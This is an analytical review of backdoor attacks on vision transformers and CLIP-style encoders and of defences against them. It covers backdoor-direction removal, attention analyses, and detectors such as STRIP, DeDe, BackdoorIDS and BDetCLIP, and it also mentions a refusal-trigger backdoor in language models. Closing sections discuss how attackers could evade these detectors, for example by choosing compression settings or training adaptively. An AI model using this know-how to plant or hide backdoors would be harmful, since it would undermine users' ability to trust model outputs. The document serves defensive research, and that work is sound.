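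Part of this striking contrast comes from the experiment's design. Tokens exchange information only through attention, so cutting all attention to the trigger stops its information from reaching the other tokens, however much attention it received before. The trigger's tokens also had an average weight of 0.71, which left at most 0.29 for all the other tokens together, so zeroing any one of those in the control removed far less attention. The experiment shows that the model needs to attend to the trigger, but not that this attention has to be unusually strong.

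To test that, an experimenter could lower the trigger's weight to what an ordinary patch receives instead of setting it to zero. Weng and colleagues propose a repair method that does something similar. When a trained detector flags the attention to a token as abnormal, the method replaces that attention with an average from clean images and rescales the rest.

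## Interventions on the activations and weights that carry a trigger

Researchers can test other quantities inside a network the way Weng and colleagues tested attention. An activation that is always high when a trigger is present may cause the attacker's output, or it may be a by-product of the actual cause. To find out which, an experimenter changes the activation while keeping the image the same, then observes the output. Adding the activation to clean images tests whether it is enough to produce the attack, and removing it from triggered images tests whether the attack depends on it.

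Changing a model's activations or weights can stop an attack simply by breaking the model, so a convincing experiment has to show that the model remains accurate on clean images and classifies triggered images correctly.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. The classifiers are 12-layer ViT-B/16 transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) or Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), with 1%, 5% or 10% of the data poisoned. Besides BadNets, Blended and WaNet, the attacks include TrojanNN, which uses a visible patch; SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image; and BPP, which slightly reduces the number of colour shades.

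### Finding the direction and removing it

The method needs pairs of images that differ only in the trigger. Write h_l(x) for the activations of image x at layer l and T(x) for the image with the trigger added. The backdoor direction at that layer is the average difference over n pairs:

r_l = (1/n) Σ [h_l(T(x)) − h_l(x)].

The two images in a pair show the same thing, so most of their content cancels out. Karayalçin and colleagues computed one version of the direction from the class token alone and another from all tokens joined into one vector. The second version can shift each part of the image differently.

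They then intervened in two ways. In steering, they added r_l to the activations of clean images and counted how many moved to the attacker's class, or subtracted it from those of triggered images and counted how many returned to their correct class. The other method edits the weights permanently. It scales the direction to length 1, written r̂, and replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

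W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W.

The edit changes the matrix that first turns patches into tokens and the output matrices of every attention step and MLP (the small network that processes each token separately). After the edit, the outputs of these matrices have no component along r̂ for any image.

To see the difference, suppose an activation consists of only two numbers, and the model gives the attacker's class when the second exceeds 3.

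| | Clean | With trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | (2, 1) | (5.2, 4.8) | (3.2, 3.8) |
| Image 2 | (4, 0) | (6.8, 4.2) | (2.8, 4.2) |

The average difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding r to a third clean image at (3, 0.5) moves it to (6, 4.5), and the model predicts the attacker's class. Subtracting r from the triggered version of image 1 gives (2.2, 0.8), close to the clean version.

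Removing r̂ from the weights deletes everything along that direction. For the triggered version of image 1, that component is 0.6 · 5.2 + 0.8 · 4.8 = 6.96, and subtracting 6.96 · r̂ leaves (1.02, −0.77). The clean version has a component of 2 and ends at (0.80, −0.60). The distance between the two versions falls from about 5 to 0.28, which makes them nearly indistinguishable to the model. But the clean version also moves, because removal deletes any ordinary content along r̂. That direction accounts for one of the two dimensions in this example, but only one of 768 in a ViT-B/16.

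### Results for 33 classifiers

The table gives averages for the 33 models whose attack success rate (ASR) was at least 90% before the edit. All figures except the number of models are percentages.

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after removal | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Triggered images classified correctly after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
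| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 51.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 56.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 64.7 |

Removing a single direction nearly always stopped the attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point on average. Triggered images were still harder to classify than clean ones, which Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least partly to the distortion the trigger causes.

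The exception was the Blended attack on CIFAR-100, whose ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9% with 5% of the data poisoned. Every other attack's ASR fell below 5%, so Blended accounts for most of the 6.7% average that remained. Its trigger is a picture blended over the whole image, which looks different in every patch, so one direction may not capture all of it. That can't be the full explanation, though, because removal worked against Blended on CIFAR-10.

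Steering gave weaker results. Adding the class-token direction at one layer sent 67.6% of clean images to the attacker's class, and subtracting it restored only 21.3% of triggered images. Steering all tokens raised these figures to 93.7% and 53.8%. Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the steering strength or steer at several layers, choices they note often matter a great deal. Steering also subtracts the same amount from every image, while removal takes out the whole component along that direction. When steering changes only the class token, the other tokens still carry the trigger and can pass it on in later layers.

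### Trigger or target class?

The experiments show that these directions influence the output, but it is less clear what each direction represents. The model classifies triggered images as the attacker's class, so in later layers the average difference between triggered and clean activations may consist largely of the model's ordinary representation of that class. In that case, removing it would stop the attack because the model could no longer recognise the class, with or without a trigger.

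The appendix gives some evidence that this happened in a few models. It lists recall for five attacks on CIFAR-100 with 5% of the data poisoned. Recall here is apparently the share of clean images of the attacker's class that the model still recognises.

| Attack | Recall before removal (%) | Recall after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91 | 70 |
| SSBA | 89 | 74 |
| BPP | 73 | 38 |
| WaNet | 75 | 14 |
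| TrojanNN | 90 | 0 |

The TrojanNN model could no longer predict the attacker's class at all. Losing one class out of 100 barely changes overall clean accuracy, since that class makes up only 1% of the test images. Correct predictions on triggered images don't rule out such a loss either, because a model that can't output the attacker's label gives its next-best guess, which is often right. The paper doesn't report a simple control, which would be to remove the attacker's class from the unedited model's possible outputs and count how many triggered images it then classifies correctly.

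The evidence is better on Tiny ImageNet. Removing the direction cut the ASR of TrojanNN from 99.8% to 0.8% with 10% of the data poisoned, while recall fell only from 92% to 88%. The direction in that model must represent something more specific than the class.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes the same problem in language models with a backdoor that makes them refuse requests. The triggered answers are refusals and the ordinary ones are not, so a simple comparison finds a direction that mostly represents refusal. The paper solves this by pairing the triggered and untriggered prompts with the same answer, so that only the trigger differs. Image classifiers have no answer text to hold constant, but an experimenter could compare the backdoor direction with the one that separates genuine images of the target class from other images.

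Another useful control is to remove a different direction and check that the attack survives. The experiments on the 33 classifiers lack this control, but *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) includes it for models that describe images. Its method deletes several directions from the change that training made to the weights. Deleting the same number of random directions from the same ten-dimensional space instead left an ASR anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on the draw. Deleting the directions with the smallest angles, which the method would have kept, left an ASR of 4.49 to 93.36% for four of six attacks, even though it discarded two to five times as much of the change and made the captions worse.

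The choice of direction therefore matters, not just the amount removed. But the backdoor does not always occupy its own directions. For WaNet and SSBA (which the paper calls ISSBA), deleting the directions that the method would have kept also reduced the ASR to 0%. The paper attributes this to the backdoors using surrounding directions that serve the normal task.

### When the trigger reaches the class token

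Steering one layer at a time shows where in the network the trigger's information is. For triggers with a fixed pattern, such as those in BadNets, TrojanNN and Blended, the all-token direction worked best in the earliest layers, where each token still describes its own patch. The class-token direction had almost no effect there because attention had not yet moved the information to the class token. Once the class-token direction began to work, its effect usually rose sharply within two or three layers.

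The WaNet, SSBA and BPP triggers reached the class token in earlier layers than triggers with fixed patterns did. SSBA did so at around layer 5 or 6 of 12 on all three datasets, with similar curves at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that these three triggers make small changes that the model can detect in every token separately, while a fixed pattern requires it to detect different things in different places.

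Blended covers the whole image but behaves like a patch trigger here because its pattern is fixed, so whether a trigger is a patch or distributed does not explain the difference in behavior. WaNet, SSBA and BPP are all faint and alter each image differently.

To check whether the pattern held beyond ViT-B/16, the team trained two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, on Tiny ImageNet with BadNets and WaNet triggers. The class-token direction for BadNets worked only in the last few layers, while the one for WaNet worked from around the middle layers onward. Swin-S has no class token, so they used the average over all tokens. The replication is useful, but all of these models are classifiers trained on small images, not foundation models. The experiments also cover only attacks in which the poisoned images carry false labels.

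### Patch and global triggers in CLIP

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, found a related difference in a foundation model using another method. Apart from a final rescaling, the finished representation is roughly the sum of everything the layers added to the residual stream:

z = z_0 + Σ c(l, h, i) + Σ m(l),

where c(l, h, i) is what attention head h in layer l brings to the class token from patch i, m(l) is the contribution of that layer's MLP and z_0 is the starting value. The similarity to a caption splits up in the same way. If a trigger raises an image's match with a banana caption by 0.09, for example, this method might attribute 0.07 to attention heads and 0.02 to MLPs.

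Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, while whole-image perturbations mainly affected MLPs. The affected heads were concentrated in the last layer, where some heads still represented their usual properties, such as colour or location. The affected MLPs were spread over several late layers.

This is fairly consistent with the steering results. A model needs attention to move information about a patch in one corner to the class token. An MLP processes one token at a time, which is enough if the trigger changes every token. In both studies, the effect of patch triggers also appears near the end of the network.

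The steering and decomposition results appear to differ on faint triggers, which reached the class token around the middle layers in the classifiers but affected late MLPs in CLIP. However, the two methods measure different things. Steering finds the layer from which a direction can change the output. The decomposition measures only what each component writes directly to the final representation, so it doesn't count the contribution of an early layer that detects the trigger and passes the information on. A late MLP may therefore be acting on a signal that has been in the class token for several layers.

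*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) trained two classifiers on CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, one with clean CIFAR-10 data and one with BadNets-poisoned data, and used an algorithm called TextSpan to describe in words what each attention head represents. Adding the trigger changed the descriptions dramatically in the backdoored model, especially in deeper layers, but had little effect on them in the clean model. The examples come from layers 20, 22 and 23 of 24, so the effect may not be limited to the last layer. The comparison with a clean model is valuable, but a changed description does not show that the head causes the attack.

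He et al. proposed detecting affected attention heads while the model is running, then either repairing those heads' contributions or rejecting images that affect too many heads. They report that these defences work. If repairing a head stops an attack, the head was helping to carry it. The design suits patch triggers better than global ones, which they report act mainly through MLPs.

### Do adversarial perturbations use the backdoor?

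A defender who doesn't know the trigger might find the backdoor direction by accident when generating adversarial examples. Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that adversarial perturbations of clean images tend to push backdoored models towards the attacker's target class. Yin and colleagues reported in 2025 that perturbing triggered images often returns them to their original class, though this takes more steps than changing the label of a clean image. Both studies used convolutional networks.

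Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the tests on their transformers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in small steps along the gradient and limits each pixel's total change, here to 8 of 255 brightness levels. They then measured the cosine between the change in the class token's activation and the backdoor direction. The table shows results for clean CIFAR-100 images and models with 10% of the data poisoned. In each pair of cosines, the first is the average for images that ended in the attacker's class and the second is the average for all others.

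| Attack | Images that ended in the attacker's class (%) | Cosine, layer 6 | Cosine, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPP | 41.5 | 0.80 / 0.23 | 0.87 / 0.12 |
| BadNets | 7.6 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.29 / −0.02 |
| WaNet | 4.0 | 0.68 / −0.13 | 0.73 / −0.06 |
| TrojanNN | 0.7 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.38 / 0.00 |
| Blended | 0.2 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.23 / 0.00 |

The values at layer 11 are weak evidence, because any image that the model assigns to the attacker's class will resemble that class near the output, whatever caused the assignment. Layer 6, halfway through the network, is more informative. There, the perturbations that led to the attacker's class had already moved the activation along the backdoor direction for BPP and WaNet, but not for the other three attacks. A likely reason is that PGD can imitate a faint trigger within its perturbation limit but can't produce a visible patch.

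A high cosine is meaningful only when compared with the cosines for the other images. In the first layer of these models, even perturbations that led elsewhere had an average cosine of −0.59 with the SSBA direction and 0.51 with the Blended direction, presumably because any fine noise resembles or opposes such patterns.

The share of images assigned to the attacker's class is also an unreliable sign of a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it was between 16% and 38% for all six attacks. For SSBA on Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 4% at a poisoning rate of 5% to 70% at a rate of 10%. In the BadNets and WaNet models on CIFAR-100, some other classes received about as many images as the attacker's class.

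*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, in CLIP, perturbing the whole image exposed a distributed backdoor, while perturbing one region exposed a patch backdoor. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial and triggered images form separate clusters in backdoored CLIP models, although both approach the same target. An adversarial perturbation can therefore reveal a backdoor's target without affecting the model in the same way as the trigger.

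In the reverse test, Karayalçin and colleagues started from triggered images. On CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, 21% to 32% of these images returned to their original class for six of the seven attacks. The paper's figures for the seventh, TrojanNN, are inconsistent, with 47.6% in the summary table and 4.9% from the image counts in the appendix. On CIFAR-10, 68% of the BadNets images returned to their original class.

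The perturbations moved late-layer activations strongly against the backdoor direction, with average cosines of −0.66 to −0.93 at layer 11 for images that returned to their original class. For most attacks, images that ended up in some other class had nearly the same values. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that PGD has to undo the backdoor feature, which would explain the extra steps. This is plausible, but any image that leaves the attacker's class must lose that class's features near the output, so the middle layers are again better evidence. In the CIFAR-10 models with 10% poisoning, the average cosine at layer 6 was already −0.73 for WaNet but −0.13 for BadNets, which did not reach −0.85 until layer 10. The reversal thus appears at about the depth where each trigger reaches the class token.

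### A detector that needs only the weights

Everything so far requires the trigger, which a defender doesn't have. Karayalçin and colleagues also devised a test that uses only the model's weights and takes about a minute. It builds on the observation that faint triggers have an effect early in the network. A classifier's last layer contains a vector c_i for each class, and the class scores highly when the final activation points along c_i. Early layers of a normal model should write little directly along such a vector. Those of a backdoored model might write more, because the backdoor links a simple pattern directly to one class.

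For each class, the test multiplies c_i by the output matrices of the first few layers and adds up all resulting values whose size exceeds a threshold t. This gives a score s_i. It then checks whether the highest score stands out:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t),

where σ is the standard deviation of all scores except the highest. A model with Z above 3 counts as backdoored, and the top class is the suspected target. If the two highest scores are 12 and 3 and the denominator is 1.5, for example, Z is 6.

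The test identified WaNet and BPP easily, over a wide range of thresholds and numbers of layers. SSBA was often a borderline case, and patch triggers such as TrojanNN left no clear sign. The test therefore complements defences based on attention maps, which tend to be weaker against triggers like WaNet and BPP.

The results shown are for backdoored models, so they don't show how often the test would flag a clean one. The formula may produce false positives. If the threshold is so high that only one class has any values above it, s_second and σ are both zero and Z equals s_top / t. Three values just above the threshold are then enough to push Z over 3. A defender would have to fix the threshold and the number of layers in advance, using clean models of the same type.

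Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls training could also evade the test fairly easily. The test needs a vector for each class, which an encoder alone doesn't have. With CLIP, a defender could use caption embeddings instead, but only for the targets they thought to write captions for.

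## Tests of detectors that screen images at test time

A user who can't tell whether an encoder has a backdoor can still screen each image before acting on the encoder's output. The detector receives an image and a possibly compromised encoder and must decide whether the image contains a trigger, but it doesn't have to identify the trigger or repair the model. Because a trigger has no effect on a clean encoder, these detectors look for signs that a trigger has activated a backdoor.

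### Watching whether the label changes

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on the fact that a typical trigger works on any image. It blends the incoming image with many clean images, one at a time, and classifies each blend. The predictions for a clean image vary with the picture blended into it, but if the image carries a trigger that survives blending, the model keeps predicting the attacker's class. STRIP flags images whose predictions have unusually low entropy, a measure of randomness that is 0 when one class gets all the probability and about 3.3 bits when ten classes are equally likely.

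In one example, Gao and colleagues used a backdoored model that labels every triggered digit as a 7. They blended an 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn. The model's predictions varied when the 8 was clean but were always 7 when it carried the trigger. On three datasets of small images, they set STRIP's threshold to flag 1% of clean images, and overall it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones.

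STRIP needs a set of clean images and a classifier on top of the encoder, and it has performed poorly on CLIP. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He et al., 2024) tested it on backdoored CLIP models with ImageNet classes, where its AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.772 for BadNets and from 0.111 to 0.273 for Blended. On a CLIP model trained from scratch on poisoned data, its AUROC was 0.061 for BadNets and 0.005 for Blended.

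An AUROC of 0.005 means that STRIP separated the images almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, because blending made predictions more random for triggered images than for clean ones. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't fix this by reversing the rule, because STRIP's AUROC on BadCLIP was 0.794, in the intended direction.

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, deal with part of this problem by looking for two opposite signs. Their detector, PatchProcessing, works as follows:

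1. Divide the image into a grid, drop some patches at random and check whether the label changes. Repeat this several times and count the changes, F_drop.
2. Do the same with all patches shuffled instead of dropped, which gives F_shuffle.
3. Flag the image if F_drop is above a threshold or F_shuffle is below another.

Dropping patches is meant to expose patch triggers. A vision transformer usually still recognises a clean image with a few patches missing, but a triggered image loses its false label when the trigger is removed. If the trigger fills one of 64 patches and each trial drops 10% of them, one trial has about a 10% chance of removing the trigger, and 20 trials have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of removing it at least once. Shuffling patches is meant to expose distributed triggers, which still work after shuffling, while the content of a clean image becomes unrecognisable.

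Doan and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 clean images to set the thresholds at the 90th percentile of F_drop and the 10th percentile of F_shuffle, so each test may flag up to a tenth of clean images by design. On a ViT with a BadNets backdoor, the detector flagged 90 to 96% of triggered images on three datasets. Its false positive rate was about 1% on CIFAR-10 and on road signs but 35% on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's text, however, gives a rate below 3% for transformers. For a distributed trigger that imitates a reflection, the detector flagged 84 to 91% of triggered images and 4 to 17% of clean ones.

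The method depends on the transformer's tolerance of missing patches. On Tiny ImageNet, it detected 12% of the reflection triggers in a ResNet-18. It also misses some attacks on transformers. In Wang, Wang and Jing's experiments with a trigger that attention maps don't reveal, the patch-dropping test flagged fewer triggered images than clean ones.

### Reconstructing the image

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) works directly on an encoder and needs no labels. Hou, Li and Yao reasoned that if a triggered photograph of a cat has the embedding of an aeroplane, an image reconstructed from that embedding will not look like a cat.

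They train a decoder to do the redrawing. It receives the suspect encoder's embedding and a few patches of the original image, which supply colours and texture. During training, the decoder usually sees 10% of the image. At test time it sees only about 1%, so it has to rely more on the embedding. The score is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction,

ℓ(x) = ‖x − h(f(x), b(x))‖²,

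where f is the suspect encoder, b(x) encodes the visible patches and h is the decoder. The stated rule flags an image if this error exceeds 1.5 times the average training error.

The decoder needs a large set of unlabelled images, which may come from a public source and may include a small share of poisoned images. For the Drupe attack, Hou and colleagues used 50,000 images, and training took an hour and eleven minutes on one graphics card. The table gives their results when half the test images carried a trigger. "Related data" means images from the dataset used to implant the backdoor, and "other data" means images from STL-10.

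| Attack | Related data: true / false positives (%) | Other data: true / false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1 / 6.9 | 97.2 / 2.8 |
| CTRL | 87.2 / 12.8 | 88.1 / 13.3 |
| Drupe | 97.6 / 2.4 | 92.1 / 7.9 |
| Carlini and Terzis | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| BadCLIP | 85.0 / 14.9 | 72.1 / 27.9 |

DeDe does well even on Drupe, which hides triggered representations among ordinary ones, because it compares the representation with the picture.

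However, the two rates in almost every cell add up to 100, as they would if Hou and colleagues had set each threshold where the detector makes both kinds of error equally often. Finding that threshold requires knowing which test images carry the trigger, so a defender who applies the 1.5 rule may get quite different rates. The team also changed the training procedure for CTRL, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do.

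The reconstructions fit the cat-and-aeroplane explanation only loosely. With the Carlini and Terzis attack, the decoder left grid-shaped gaps in the triggered images and reproduced the rest mostly unchanged. The error was large enough to detect, but the decoder did not draw the attacker's target.

### Attention hijacking and restoration

BackdoorIDS needs only the encoder and the image under test. Huang and colleagues base it on two claims about what happens as the detector gradually covers a triggered image. The first, "attention hijacking", is that while the trigger is active, the encoder attends almost entirely to it, so covering other parts of the image barely changes the embedding. The second, "attention restoration", is that once enough of the trigger is hidden, attention returns to the ordinary content and the embedding jumps. The embedding of a clean image should instead change smoothly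 as more of the image is covered.

Huang and colleagues claim that both patch and distributed triggers hijack the model's attention. Their evidence is a set of example attention maps and a plot of embeddings, with no measurement across many images. As a general claim about attention, this conflicts with measurements on WaNet and PASTA, two attacks that succeed while attention maps stay almost normal. The detector also works on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have no attention layers.

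It can work without hijacking, though, because it measures only embeddings. The two-term objective behind many encoder attacks offers a simpler explanation. This objective makes the content of a triggered image largely irrelevant to its representation, so covering that content should change the representation little until the trigger fails.

### How BackdoorIDS works

The detector divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid and covers the 256 patches one after another in random order. It uses only the first three-quarters of this sequence, because even a clean image's embedding changes abruptly when the image is almost entirely covered. This gives roughly 190 versions of the image, and the encoder computes an embedding e for each.

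The detector then measures how closely the first k embeddings lie together, with k = 5 by default. For embeddings i and j, the cosine distance is

d(i, j) = 1 − cos(e_i, e_j).

The average distance from embedding i to the others, and the average of those averages, are

P_i = (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} d(i, j), and P = (1/k) Σ P_i.

Huang and colleagues call P the local density, although it is a distance and gets smaller as the embeddings get closer. In the last step, the clustering method DBSCAN groups all the embeddings, joining those within a radius of s · P of one another where enough of them lie close together. The scaling factor s is fixed in advance. The detector treats the image as clean if all the embeddings fall into one cluster, and as triggered if they form more than one.

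This shortened example uses eight embeddings, k = 3, s = 5 and a minimum of three embeddings per cluster. The distances are invented and, for simplicity, add up along the sequence.

| Image | Distances between successive embeddings |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 |
| Triggered | 0.002, 0.002, 0.003, 0.002, 0.300, 0.006, 0.006 |

For the clean image, the distances among the first three embeddings are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04. Their average is P = 0.027, so the radius is 0.133. Every step in the sequence is much shorter than that, so DBSCAN puts all the embeddings in one cluster.

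For the triggered image, the same calculation gives P = 0.0027 and a radius of 0.0133. The first five embeddings form one cluster. The next step, where the mask disables the trigger, is more than twenty times the radius. The last three embeddings form a second cluster, so the detector flags the image.

The example also suggests how false positives arise. If the first few masks on a clean photograph cover plain sky, the embedding hardly moves, P is tiny, and the radius becomes so small that an ordinary change later in the sequence splits the cluster. Two of the paper's results fit this explanation. Raising k, which bases the radius on more of the sequence, sharply lowers the false positive rate. Using an 8-by-8 grid, where each mask covers four times the area, lowers it from 25.76% to 6.67% for BadCLIP on a vision transformer.

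### Results in five attack settings

Huang and colleagues compared BackdoorIDS with PatchProcessing and DeDe, and they trained DeDe's decoder on STL-10. In each setting, 5% of the test images carried a trigger. Each cell shows the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, in per cent.

| Attack and encoder | PatchProcessing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 84.32 / 22.73 | 89.01 / 18.50 | 95.78 / 17.38 |
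| Drupe, ResNet-34 | 74.66 / 25.13 | 69.94 / 20.94 | 82.75 / 19.18 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ResNet-50 | 63.11 / 31.84 | 70.20 / 25.26 | 93.08 / 28.38 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ViT-B/32 | 82.97 / 26.78 | 55.12 / 27.97 | 95.84 / 25.76 |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 41.00 / 27.54 | 7.00 / 29.68 | 97.00 / 23.78 |

BackdoorIDS caught the most triggered images in every setting, and another method raised fewer false alarms only on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. BackdoorIDS had its largest lead on BadVision, the only attack in the comparison with a distributed trigger. But that test used only 100 triggered images, and the comparison left out WaNet, Blended and CTRL. Results on one attack are therefore the only support for the claim that BackdoorIDS handles distributed triggers as well as patches.

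On BadVision, DeDe flagged 29.68% of the clean images but only 7.00% of the triggered ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this failure to complex photographs, which are harder to reconstruct. That would explain the false positives on clean images, but not why DeDe flagged so few triggered ones. The decoder must have reconstructed triggered images better than clean ones, the opposite of what the method assumes.

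DeDe also did worse on Drupe here than in its own paper, where a decoder trained on STL-10 caught 92.1% of triggered images with 7.9% false positives. The new test used road signs, which look little like the photographs in STL-10, and Huang and colleagues argue that DeDe depends heavily on how similar its training images are to the encoder's. The choice of threshold may also explain part of the difference. On BadCLIP with STL-10, the new results for the ResNet-50 encoder are fairly close to those of Hou and colleagues, who used a transformer.

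BackdoorIDS had its lowest true positive rate on Drupe, perhaps because that attack avoids forming a tight cluster. Many of the triggered images that the detector missed were harmless, since the attack succeeded on only 48.98% of them, compared with 89.51% of those it caught. Counting only missed images on which the trigger worked, Huang and colleagues put the remaining ASR at 7.59%, down from 83.05%. However, the published counts for this test imply a false positive rate of 17.8%, not the reported 19.18%, and a remaining ASR of about 8.4%, not 7.59%.

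BackdoorIDS is reasonably fast because the encoder can process the masked images in parallel. It took 0.2 seconds per image for CLIP with the vision transformer. It took 3.2 seconds for LLaVA-1.5, on top of the 9.9 seconds the chatbot needed.

### What a flag is worth

If a share q of the images carries a trigger, the share of flags that are correct is

q · TPR / (q · TPR + (1 − q) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For BadCLIP on the vision transformer these are 95.84% and 25.76%. The test set contained 2,500 triggered and 47,500 clean images, so the detector raised about 2,400 correct flags and 12,200 false ones. Even with 5% of the images triggered, only about 16% of flags were right.

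If one image in 10,000 carries the trigger, a million images include 100 triggered ones. The detector catches about 96 of them but also flags about 257,600 clean images, so roughly one flagged image in 2,700 carries the trigger. There are too many flagged images to check by hand, and rejecting them all would turn away about a quarter of the clean images.

With the 8-by-8 grid, the true positive rate falls to 86.4%, but the much lower false positive rate outweighs this loss. If 5% of images carried a trigger, about 41% of flagged images would be triggered. If one in 10,000 did, about one flagged image in 770 would be. Huang and colleagues also report that a large k brings the false positive rate close to zero while the detector still catches substantially more triggered images than the older methods. Settings like these would have been a more useful default than the ones in the main comparison.

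These calculations assume that the encoder has a backdoor, as every encoder in the comparison did. On a clean encoder every flag is false, and the comparison doesn't show how often the detector would flag an image. A user therefore can't tell from a high rate of flags whether the encoder is compromised without knowing the usual rate for clean encoders of the same type.

False positives also reduce the accuracy of the whole system. When Huang and colleagues counted every flagged image as an error, clean accuracy for BadCLIP on the vision transformer fell from 61.39% to 46.92%. The false positive rate largely explains this drop. If the detector flagged correctly and incorrectly classified clean images at the same rate, accuracy would be 61.39% · (1 − 0.2576), or 45.6%. The detector also reduced the ASR from 99.99% to 4.12%.

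A defender might reduce false alarms by running the detector twice with different random masks and rejecting only images flagged both times. Over ten masking orders, the false positive rate for BadCLIP on the vision transformer had a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. Even if flags fell at random on the 47,500 clean images, the rate would vary by only about 0.2 points, so a stable rate doesn't show that the detector flagged the same images every time. But the observed variation is somewhat smaller than that, which suggests that some clean images are flagged under most masking orders. A second run would help less with those images.

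### Settings and image quality

Huang and colleagues set the scaling factor s to 5 for the two ResNets trained from scratch, and to 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. They explain that embeddings from large pretrained encoders change less when the first few patches are removed, so the radius needs a larger multiplier. This qualifies the claim that the detector needs only the encoder and one image, because someone with a different kind of encoder, such as DINO, would have to guess s or collect clean images to measure how often the detector flags them. Huang and colleagues recommend a large s when in doubt, because raising s in their tests quickly lowered the false positive rate and only slightly lowered the true positive rate.

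On BadCLIP with the vision transformer, the detector worked at moderate JPEG compression but failed once the quality setting dropped below 40 out of 100. Huang and colleagues think this happens because compression removes fine detail from large images. On BadEncoder, which uses much smaller images, the true positive rate fell only slightly even at a quality of 20. The attack success rate did not rise, so the trigger was probably failing on the missed images. Attackers can choose how to compress the images they submit, so they would benefit from any quality setting at which the trigger still works but the detector fails. Added noise had little effect on BadCLIP detection and gradually raised the false positive rate on BadEncoder.

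### Using captions to screen images for CLIP

BDetCLIP uses CLIP's text encoder, which the other detectors do not use. For each class, a language model writes several sentences describing features such as shape and colour. It also writes one unrelated sentence, which the detector adds to a plain caption. For example, "a photo of a goldfish" might be followed by a sentence about a busy street. A clean image's similarity to these texts should depend on whether they describe the class or include unrelated content. A triggered image's similarity should vary less, because its embedding reflects a trigger that has no meaning in words.

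For image x, write v for its embedding, scaled to length 1. For class j, let a_j be the average embedding of the descriptions and b_j the embedding of the text with the unrelated sentence, both also scaled to length 1. The score adds up the differences in similarity over all classes:

Ω(x) = Σ_j (v · a_j − v · b_j).

The detector flags images with a low score. Because v is the same in every term, the sum simplifies to

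Ω(x) = v · w, with w = Σ_j (a_j − b_j).

Because the vector w depends only on the texts, BDetCLIP measures how far an image's embedding lies along one fixed direction, from rambling captions towards descriptive ones. It should work when an attack moves triggered images to a region where this value is low, and fail when they end up among ordinary images.

The results fit this interpretation. For BadNets, Blended and variants of both that poison only correctly labelled images, the AUROC on ImageNet was between 0.930 and 0.993. For BadCLIP, which moves triggered images close to real photographs of the target class, it was 0.694, lower than STRIP's. After the user fine-tuned the BadCLIP model with CleanCLIP, the AUROC rose to 0.909, although the attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time.

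Niu and colleagues do not report true and false positive rates in these comparisons, so BDetCLIP is hard to compare with BackdoorIDS. For BadCLIP on CLIP with a ResNet-50, the area under the ROC curve for BackdoorIDS can be roughly estimated by drawing straight lines from its one reported pair of rates to the curve's two endpoints. This gives about 0.82, against 0.694 for BDetCLIP. The comparison is only an indication because each team trained its own backdoored models.

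Once the sentences exist, BDetCLIP can screen 50,000 images in just over three minutes, while STRIP took more than four hours. TeCo, which compares predictions under different kinds of image corruption, took more than ten hours. TeCo came closest to BDetCLIP in detection performance, with an average AUROC of 0.881 to 0.945 for three target classes, against 0.946 to 0.975 for BDetCLIP.

To compute the score, the defender needs the text encoder and a list of classes, but no clean images or access to the model's weights. Because it needs a text encoder, the method can't be used with image-only encoders such as DINO. Raising the word limit for the unrelated sentences from 10 to 30 lowered the AUROC for Blended from 0.887 to 0.644 but barely changed it for BadNets.

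### Attackers who know the detector

None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector it was tested against. An attacker who controls training could attempt this, but the experiments on BackdoorIDS, including those in the appendix, don't test such an attacker. BackdoorIDS relies on a sudden jump when the trigger fails, and its design doesn't guarantee that every backdoor will fail suddenly. BDetCLIP looks even more vulnerable, because its score depends on a single direction in the embedding space. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might use their findings to evade it, but they leave tests of this to future work.

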